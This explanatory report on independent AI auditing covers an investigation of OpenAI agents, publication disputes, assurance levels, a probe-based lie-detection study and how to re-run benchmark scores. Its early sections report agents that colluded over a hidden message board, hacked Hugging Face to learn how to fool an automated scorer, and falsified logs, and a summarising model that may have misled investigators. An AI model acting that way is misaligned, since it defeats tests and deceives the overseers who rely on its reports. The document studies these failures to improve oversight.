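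The original plan was a single visit, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. OpenAI then invited the team back on August 5 and 6 and again on August 15 and 16, for six days in all. The extra visits changed the report considerably. During the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used an improvised message board at the centre of the incident. Allowing for overlap, the team reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. It also discovered that a recurring term on the board, which it had taken for a phase of some project, was an agent's name.

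To test whether their records were complete, the investigators then drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Other auditors who depend on a developer for records could use the same method whenever two sets of records should match.

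The team could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but it could request more data, and it spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It had no access to the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The team therefore could not test whether the model still cheated when given solvable tasks, and it had to judge the benchmark's role mainly from records of what the agents did and wrote.

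The three investigators also had only six days to read more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously and deceptively. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

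OpenAI had agreed that the investigators could publish the scope and general terms of the engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some figures and some context about how the main model was trained and used. After further feedback from the company, the investigators made corrections and edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

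The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". Readers can therefore assume that they know where the important redactions are. However, the statement covers only material that the investigators saw and could not publish, not records they never received or questions they had no permission to ask.

### Two accounts of one incident

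OpenAI published its own 37-page report on August 26, the same day as the investigators' 91-page report. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work, but they did not see its report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

| | METR and Redwood Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 7 | A brief discussion of events from June 26 | Related activity from May onwards, and how staff responded |
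| July 7 to 13 | How the agents organised themselves, what they were trying to do and what they tried to hide | The steps of the break-in and what the agents reached |
| After July 13 | Out of scope | Activity against OpenAI's own systems, detection and disclosure |
| Prevention | Out of scope | Plans for security, monitoring, model alignment and incident response |

The outsiders' most useful addition was to explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face. The Decoder described the goal as stealing test solutions, and OpenAI calls the agents' actions a by-product of their attempts to solve the tests. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. But the agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked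 so that they could fool it. A company that thought the agents only wanted the answers might hide the answers better without addressing the main reason for the attack.

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded output. The team found only small, obvious experiments of this sort, but even these are a reason for auditors not to assume that logs are reliable. The report quotes many of the agents' messages, so readers can judge some of the evidence. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report leaves out the prompt the agents received and the example messages its staff had shown at a security conference in August. The outside investigators describe the prompt in general terms.

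Only OpenAI could report what had happened inside the company. Agents in training runs were already leaving one another messages in May, and an internal team noticed some of this late that month. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed the tests on July 7. Hugging Face announced a breach on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until July 20.

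The June 27 alert fell within the period set for the investigation, but none of the investigators' seven questions concerned what OpenAI's staff had done. Of the two reports, only OpenAI's covers the decision to let the run continue, perhaps the most important human decision in the incident. Its account is fairly credible, partly because it is unflattering. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to help validate key findings. But an outside investigator could have asked why the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the importance of the message board.

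Neither report establishes whether OpenAI's fixes will work or how often its models behave this way in other settings. The cause is only partly clear. OpenAI found the worst behaviour where agents had a lot of time and a task that may have been impossible, and it notes that agents based on the main model had access to a message board during training. Wijk and colleagues agree about the impossible tasks, but they had no mandate to examine the training.

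Hugging Face had its own logs and published its own account in July. An affected company's records are especially valuable because the developer does not control them. Future agreements could explicitly allow investigators to consult the victims of an incident and compare their logs with the developer's.

### Did the terms leave room for independence?

Some critics objected to calling this an independent investigation. OpenAI had set the dates, limited the questions and controlled which non-public material the team could publish. The investigators couldn't use the main model, and they relied on another of the models involved to read the evidence. OpenAI could also decline to invite them next time. The critics thought OpenAI got credit for an outside investigation without submitting to a real one. One suggested standard was the level of access given to the US National Transportation Safety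 Board, the public body that investigates air crashes.

The investigators provided some support for this criticism. They acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that they did not want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although the investigators stood by their substantive conclusions.

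Others replied that OpenAI had invited the team back twice when its data proved incomplete. They said it had also handed over more than a thousand transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, which a company interested only in good publicity might not have done. They also argued that a limited outside check was better than relying on OpenAI's account alone.

The investigators seem to have decided for themselves what the evidence showed, and they published findings that were uncomfortable for OpenAI. Readers can put considerable trust in their answers to the seven questions, allowing for the unreliable AI analysis. But the report provides very little evidence about OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its response, because the agreement excluded both. The critics are also right that the return visits depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Without those visits, the team would have had only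 about a fifth of the transcripts it eventually used. An agreement could instead give investigators the right to extend their work if the records turn out to be incomplete.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for a broader role for outside investigators. She thinks developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove cleanly. She argues that investigators should develop their own hypotheses, look for new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This would let outside scientists form their own views, let other developers learn which safety methods work, and help expose incompetent or overly friendly evaluators. The Hugging Face report fell somewhat short of this ideal because the team described its methods but did not publish its prompts or code.

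### The October 2026 negotiations over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly supported the right of outside evaluators to publish. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. On October 13, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters cited two unnamed people familiar with the discussions.

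The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The fear is reasonable, because a few specialists may work with several competitors, and one sentence about a training method could save a rival months of research. Both companies were also seeking very high valuations ahead of possible stock market listings. But another person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

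According to sources cited in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

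Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. A right to approve reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call for no editorial control, even if the right applies only to new evaluators. It presumably covers Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. New evaluators may well misunderstand a developer's systems, but the developer can point out their mistakes without the power to block a report. OpenAI's position is easier to reconcile with its promise, provided it doesn't treat information as "secret details" just because it is embarrassing.

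Reuters also saw a contract stating that the companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, according to Stan. The terms METR has disclosed for its own work are more restrictive.

### What the companies agreed afterwards

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. It cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity as reasons for not making everything public.

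Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not veto the conclusions of the six METR evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) added that the company could require them to redact certain sensitive findings. METR therefore decides its overall verdict, but Anthropic can limit how much of the non-public evidence readers see.

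Earlier in the year, METR had worked on similar terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's summary in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

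The effect of a right to redact can vary greatly with how a company uses it. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general terms, yet readers still saw dozens of quotations and detailed figures. Anthropic used much the same right to remove most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of the company's research speed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

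Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complained that the public had received the verdict without the evidence. Even so, METR's access gave readers new information. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, though Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR could therefore show that Anthropic's public statement, though accurate, was misleading about how close the company was to the threshold.

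These arrangements bind only the companies that agreed to them. The other signatories of the White House accord can negotiate different terms.

### Workable compromises

An agreement can limit redactions in advance to a fixed list of grounds, such as information that would help an attacker, personal data, and trade secrets that would give a competitor a material advantage. Embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit would not be on the list. The trade-secret ground needs particular care because, if it covers anything that could speed up other developers, it could justify removing most of the interesting evidence from an assessment of research speed.

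The developer could therefore be required to offer a substitute for whatever it removes, such as a range for an exact figure or a paraphrase for a quotation. The auditor could also publish its assessment of the redactions. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it read the unredacted version and judged the redactions against four criteria, including their general scope and whether METR agreed with the company's stated reasons. If the auditor and the developer still disagreed, a third person whom both trusted with the material could decide.

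Someone other than the managers whose work is under review should receive the full report. The auditor could send it directly to the board's audit committee, so directors would notice if the public version gave a milder impression. A regulator with the full reports could see whether one developer redacted far more than the others. Each extra copy increases the risk of a leak, and a public body may have to answer requests for its documents. Secure reading rooms would reduce both problems, since the regulator's staff could read the report without keeping a copy.

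Developers need time to correct factual errors, because an outsider who misreads a log can damage a company unfairly. But a company with an unlimited right of review can delay bad news until a newer model makes it irrelevant. The agreement could give the developer ten working days to send corrections and proposed redactions. The auditor could then publish. The Hugging Face team published 91 pages ten days after its last visit, while OpenAI's own investigation was still under way, so a short deadline is feasible. An unpatched security flaw could justify a longer delay, up to a fixed maximum. If the auditor rejected a correction, the developer could publish its objection alongside the report.

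The report should also list the limits on the work. Wijk and colleagues disclosed their questions, dates, data sources and missing records, and their free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. A standard list could add requests the developer refused, interviews it did not allow, and changes of emphasis the auditor made at the developer's suggestion. Readers would then know whether the auditor found no problems after a thorough search or because it lacked access.

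Confidentiality rules can address the fear of leaks without giving the developer control over publication. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted levels, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Rules could also bar an individual evaluator from working inside two rival companies at once, but allow their organisation to send different people to each. The organisation could still compare the companies' safety practices at a level of detail that does not expose their secrets. If a developer's employees must watch evaluators at work, they could do so around the most sensitive systems and stay out of interviews, because staff may be reluctant to criticise managers in front of a colleague.

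A multiyear contract would make it harder for a developer to dismiss an auditor over a critical report, especially if the auditor may publicly announce an early termination and the developer's stated reason for it.

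## What the auditor needs to see

An auditor who is free to publish can still report only on what the developer lets them see. Besides access to the model, they may need evidence about the company, such as its training data, its records and what its staff know. How much they need depends on the claim they are checking.

### Kinds of access

| Access | A claim it helps to check | A claim it can't settle |
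|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The model refuses a given list of harmful requests | The model lacks a dangerous ability |
| Output probabilities | An update made a particular harmful answer less likely | The model believes what it tells users |
| Internal activations and weights | Safety training removed an ability and did not merely hide it | Customers get the same model with the same safeguards |
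| Training data | The developer removed papers on dangerous pathogens before training | The model can't work out the missing facts from what remained |
| Logs and records | Staff ran the promised tests before a release | Nothing harmful happened outside the systems that keep logs |
| Staff interviews | Employees know whom to tell when a model misbehaves | The monitoring system catches most misbehaviour |

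An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can show that it has a dangerous ability but can't easily show that it lacks one. A working cyberattack proves that the model can write one, but a failed attempt may mean that the model is incapable, that the auditor prompted it badly, or that it recognised the test and held back. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test versions without guardrails too, to see how much harm the model could do if the guardrails failed.

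An auditor can learn more about rare behaviour from a model's output probabilities than from its answers alone. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. An auditor who sees only the answers, and gets 100 refusals in a row, can conclude that the true rate of harmful answers is probably below 3%. If the model receives 100,000 such requests a day, that could still mean almost 3,000 harmful answers a day. With the probabilities, the auditor can also calculate how likely the model was to give a particular harmful answer, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. But the result covers only the wording the auditor thought of, and a harmful answer can be worded in many other ways.

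Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes an input. An auditor can, for example, search them for signs that the model is lying. An auditor who has the weights can also train the model a little further. If a supposedly missing ability quickly comes back, the developer's safety training probably hid it without removing it.

Even with complete access to a model, an auditor can't establish how the company trained it or uses it. METR, for example, had to question Anthropic to learn that the company might have penalised Claude Opus 4 in training for writing about misbehaviour.

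Records can also be wrong, like the transcripts that agents falsified in the Hugging Face case. Brundage and colleagues recommend tracking a company's use of computing power to check that it matches what the company reports. If a company used a million chip-hours in a month and its records account for only 800,000, the auditor should ask whether the rest went into an undisclosed training run.

### The AI Assurance Levels

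An auditor with detailed access to one part of a company can reach a correct finding that misleads readers about the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen. An auditor may examine a safe public model while the company runs a riskier one internally. The developer may add a tool or relax a filter after the audit. Components that are safe separately may be dangerous together, for instance when software chains a model's answers into a long series of actions. A company may also protect its public product well but store the model's weights on a poorly secured internal server, where a thief could steal them and run the model without safeguards.

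Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how many such errors an audit could have missed. Each level gives the auditor all the access of the previous level, plus more.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system for a few weeks or months, with output probabilities, chain of thought and the option to switch off safety filters; some internal documents and interviews | Most of the company's statements about itself and its training | The tests found no evidence of a particular dangerous ability |
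| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the internal workings of key systems, over months; samples of logs and training data; computing records, safety arguments, records of decisions, and interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure |
| AAL-3, high | The full workings of all models, over several years; training data; continuous monitoring; any decision, process or relevant employee | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | There are no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size |
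| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, tests of the chips themselves and unannounced inspections, with several independent teams at work continuously | Nobody has found an entirely new way to evade the checks or an unknown flaw in established cryptography | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it has tried to cheat |

At AAL-1, an auditor might notice that a company's documents flatly contradict its policy, but would mostly have to trust the documents. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model under audit is the one customers use. This can expose sloppy work and cherry-picked results. A developer could still hide a model from the auditor at either level, and only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to catch deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues took the idea for AAL-4 from arms control. They think it might one day be used to verify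 an agreement between the United States and China, since even an AAL-3 audit would not satisfy someone who expected the company to take every chance to cheat.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, for example companies that had a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the past year. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in standard methods and in ways to protect their secrets. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible. They estimated, with great uncertainty, that AAL-3 would become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, provided that major investment began soon. Cost is another obstacle, because a top-level audit could cost several million dollars a year.

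Audits do not always fit one level. The Hugging Face investigators saw more internal transcripts than AAL-1 calls for, but they had less time and could not question the main model. Calling that investigation "AAL-1" would overstate some of its evidence and understate the rest. An auditor who uses the scale should therefore list any part of the level that the developer did not provide.

The levels are also based on expert judgement. Nobody has yet measured how many errors auditors find at AAL-2 that they would miss at AAL-1.

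### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used three simulated audits to measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access. They also varied how many queries the auditor could send and how much computing power it could use for its own analysis.

Goyal and colleagues used a small neural network, called a "probe", as the auditor. They trained it on cases where they knew the right answer, then tested it on new ones. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final answer. At higher levels, it received the scores or probabilities behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers (its successive stages of internal processing), starting with the one nearest the output. They used the number of parameters in the probe to represent computing power. They ran every combination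 of access, queries and probe size 64 times with different random settings.

| Audit task | Models under audit | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect a developer that reports false answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
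| Detect lies by a language model | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 |

**Fairness.** A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants to accept or reject. Its fairness gap here is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues trained the 1,650 classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for treating the groups differently and penalising others for it, so that the gaps varied widely. They trained the probe on 1,155 of the classifiers and used 253 for the final test.

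More queries and computing power helped most. With a probe of at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The gap in acceptance rates between two groups is a property of the model's outputs, and the main difficulty in measuring it is having too few of them. If an auditor simply compares the rates of two groups of equal size, the typical error is at most about 1/√*n* for *n* queries in total, which is 0.5 with 4 queries, 0.1 with 100 and 0.01 with 10,000. Looking inside the model does little to reduce this sampling error.

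**False answers.** In the second task, a dishonest developer received a query and reported the model's response to a different input. To make this hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar input that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence. They measured the chance that the probe would give a random false response a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Guessing would achieve 0.5 on this measure, and perfect detection would achieve 1.

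A probe that saw only the final answers scored about 0.50, however large it was and however many queries it had. A bare "yes" or "no" carries no trace of the input that produced it. Averaged over all the query and computing budgets, access to the score behind the answer added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, well above guessing but far from reliable. For probes with deeper access, more queries helped up to about 100 per model. Making the probe larger rarely helped.

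The third task, detecting lies, used existing records of conversations with four openly available language models: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The models had judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

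| What the probe had | Average score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Giving the probe the hidden layer nearest the output raised its score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral, and full access added 0.08 for Gemma and 0.21 for Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

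Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew something after the user had stated a harmful purpose. With the most transcripts and full access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, where a model under pressure gave a different answer from its usual one, the probes did no better than guessing for Llama and Mistral. Extra transcripts often made these results slightly worse, and deeper access did the same for some lies. The probes had probably learned features of the training lies that other lies do not share. An auditor who reports 98% accuracy on familiar kinds of lie may therefore still have a poor detector for other kinds.

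### When one resource can replace another

Extra queries can replace deeper access when the outputs contain the information and the auditor only needs more of them. In the fairness task, a large probe with 100 queries was accurate without access to the model's internals. An auditor checking a similar claim could accept a developer's refusal to give access to the internals and ask for more queries instead.

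If the outputs contain no trace of the answer, extra queries don't help. The probe that looked for false answers did no better than chance, even with 1,400 queries per model, because none of the queries was informative.

Lie detection fell between these cases. With thirty times as many transcripts, a probe without access to the hidden layer scored 0.90, almost matching the 0.92 of a probe with access. For Mistral, extra transcripts could close the gap completely. Seeing inside the model helped most when the probe had few transcripts.

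When negotiating access, the auditor and the developer should agree on the claim before trading one resource for another. Otherwise, a developer could offer a generous number of queries for an audit in which no number would be enough. Goyal and colleagues similarly recommend that rules specify access, data and computing power together for each kind of audit.

The experiment has important limits. All three audits were simulations, and the small classifiers in two of them took only five inputs each. The third used much larger language models, but on only one task with benchmark data. The researchers did not vary access to weights, training data, company records or staff. The results are also lower bounds, since a better probe might achieve more with the same resources. However, the study's main charts show the best of the 64 runs on the test cases, and a real auditor could not identify that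 run because they would not know the right answers.

### Is black-box access enough?

In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. Auditors with access to the model's internals can attack it more effectively, study how it reaches its answers and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. They can also examine how the company built the model if they have documents and data from outside it.

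The results on false answers strongly support this argument, because an auditor who relied on the developer to pass on bare answers could not tell honest ones from false ones. The lie-detection results support it too, since the best scores required looking inside the model. Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which teams searched a language model for an objective that researchers had hidden in it. A team with the weights and training data found the objective, but the team with only query access did not. A single exercise can't show how often that would happen.

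The fairness results qualify the argument, because an auditor can check some claims well from outputs alone. The lie-detection results also suggest that "white-box access" is too broad a demand for some tasks. One hidden layer provided nearly all the benefit for three of the four language models, so a developer might be able to supply activations from that layer and withhold the weights. But the auditor would need some assurance that the activations were genuine. Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than an answer, but auditors would need a sophisticated probe and many samples to catch a developer faking them.

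The experiment left out further training of the model and the study of company documents, so it doesn't show whether outputs would be enough in audits that depend on them. One example is an audit of the claim that a model can't help make a weapon, because a black-box test may miss an ability that further training would reveal.

### Secure ways to give access

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Goyal and colleagues point out that even people with ordinary query access can sometimes extract training data, work out features of a model's design or train a rival model on its answers. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Privacy law protects some of the data auditors may want to read, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information.

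These concerns are mostly about copying and leaks, so developers can address many of them by controlling how auditors see the material:

- **On-site reading rooms.** Auditors work at the developer's offices or on its monitored devices, and can read documents or run tests without taking anything away. The developer might also learn which tests to prepare for by watching them, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the developer can't observe or influence.
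- **Restricted teams.** Only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members stay out of business decisions that the information could influence. The disadvantage for an audit is that the person who reads a restricted file may not know about a related clue that a colleague has found elsewhere.
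- **Filtered summaries.** A person or an AI model summarises material that is too sensitive to share. The auditor then has to trust the summary, and AI summaries can leave out the most important fact, as the Hugging Face investigators found.
- **Secure enclaves.** Special hardware runs the auditor's tests on the developer's model while keeping each side's material hidden from the other. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but by January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

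Auditors can test filtered summaries by comparing a random sample with the originals, perhaps in a reading room. If 5% of the summaries omit something important, a sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 0.5% do, the chance falls to 22%. Random checks are therefore good at catching a careless summariser but could easily miss a few deliberate omissions. An auditor looking for deception should also choose some originals based on their likely contents.

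Brundage and colleagues want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly, because a developer can obstruct a short audit by taking weeks to answer a request. They also want auditors to have enough computing power and technical help to use the access they receive, since permission to inspect a model's internals is of little use to a team that can't run the model.

### The UK institute's access dispute

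Leading developers have voluntarily let AISI test their models before release. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved partners, without giving it to the institute first. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), similar American organisations did receive the model, and it was the first time AISI had been absent from Anthropic's pre-release tests. Anthropic announced that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible.

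Three weeks later, on September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test them. The evidence about OpenAI is weaker because the company declined to comment, neither confirming that it had withheld a model nor giving a reason.

Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) that the White House had asked both companies to wait until US officials had tested their new models. A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, and that it aimed to secure American systems before partners received the models. The policy could also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision, although Anthropic declined to comment on the request. A government can reasonably want to fix its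 own weaknesses before others learn how to exploit them, but holding back the models removed an experienced outside tester just before release. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that only Washington would get to review frontier AI.

The US government reversed its position in October. In *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, Stan (2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had worked closely with the US to keep its access and that he was "very confident" AISI would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

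A contract with each developer would give AISI some protection if a company changed its mind, but less if the US government objected. In June, the US temporarily banned foreign users from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and neither a contract nor a British law could have compelled their developer to defy the ban. Having evaluators in several countries, including the United States, would make it less likely that one government's decision leaves a new model without any outside check.

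## Repeating a developer's tests

An auditor who can run a developer's model can repeat the test behind a reported score. But the score also depends on the instructions, tools and computing budget the model is given, so two careful teams can ask the same model the same questions and get results more than ten percentage points apart. The auditor has to rule out differences in test conditions as the cause of a mismatch before concluding that the developer's figure is wrong.

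### How to repeat a test

1. Establish exactly what the developer claims. A score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, could cover all the problems or only some. OpenAI scored two of its 2025 models on 477 of the 500 problems because of technical trouble, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models.
2. Obtain the same model version. Compressing a model makes it cheaper to run but can lower its scores. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a compressed version of this Chinese model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users.
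3. Match the prompt, settings and tools. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. When a model works as an agent, the scaffold usually matters more. This is the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and memory. Epoch AI reports that changing it moved scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.
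4. Match the number of attempts and the computing budget. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 76% chance of solving it at least once in four (1 − 0.7⁴).
5. Check the set-up by reproducing a score that nobody disputes. CAISI first matched Z.ai's own results on two simpler tests. If it had failed, the likeliest cause would have been a mistake in how it was running the model.
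6. Run the test and look for failures that have nothing to do with ability. Some companies that host open models return errors or cut answers short, and a scoring program may count these as wrong. Missing answers can also inflate a score. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI's o3 answered only 37 of 100 puzzles at its highest setting and got 82% of those right. It tended to finish the easier puzzles first, so ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the test, kept this result off its leaderboard.
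7. Compare the two scores, allowing for chance.

If the developer keeps the model on its own servers, the auditor also has to trust that the developer is serving the version it named. Goyal and colleagues found that answers alone can be useless for detecting a substituted response.

### Could chance explain the gap?

Suppose a developer reports 60% and the auditor's re-run gives 54%. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor divides it by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would typically vary if both sides repeated their tests with fresh questions:

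z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two scores as fractions, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. With 300 independent questions in each run, the standard error is √(0.24/300 + 0.2484/300), or about 4 points, so the gap is about 1.5 standard errors. If the model's true score were the same in both runs, a gap at least this large would occur about 14% of the time. With 1,500 questions in each run, the standard error falls to 1.8 points and the gap is about 3.3 standard errors. A gap at least that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

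When an auditor repeats a test, a gap between the two scores that chance could explain does not confirm the developer's score. Auditors often treat a gap as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. By that standard, a comparison with 300 questions per run would detect a six-point overstatement only about a third of the time, and one with 1,500 would detect it about 90% of the time.

The formula assumes that the two runs use separate random samples of questions. In practice, auditors usually repeat the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard in both runs. The auditor should then use a paired comparison, which counts only the questions where the results differ:

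z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

In this formula, *b* is the number of questions the model got right only in the developer's run, and *c* is the number it got right only in the re-run. Suppose both runs used the same 300 questions, and the model got 180 right in the developer's run and 162 in the re-run. If it got 150 questions right in both runs, *b* is 30 and *c* is 12, and the gap is 18/√42, or about 2.8 standard errors. The six-point gap that looked like possible chance now looks like a real difference. This calculation requires the developer's result for every question, which developers seldom publish with a headline score.

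### How often developers' scores hold up

Independent results have closely matched developers' scores on at least one widely used test. Epoch AI compared published scores for eight leading models from 2023 to 2025 with its own results on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. The largest difference was 2.8 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Seven of the published scores came from the developers. Six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, but on average the seven were only about one point higher.

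This is good evidence against large, routine exaggeration on GPQA Diamond. But Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so it could easily have missed scores inflated by 3 or 4 points. Multiple-choice questions are also among the easiest tests to repeat. Yet in an earlier comparison on the same test, Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different settings but could not identify which ones, because evaluators often do not report their prompts.

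### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

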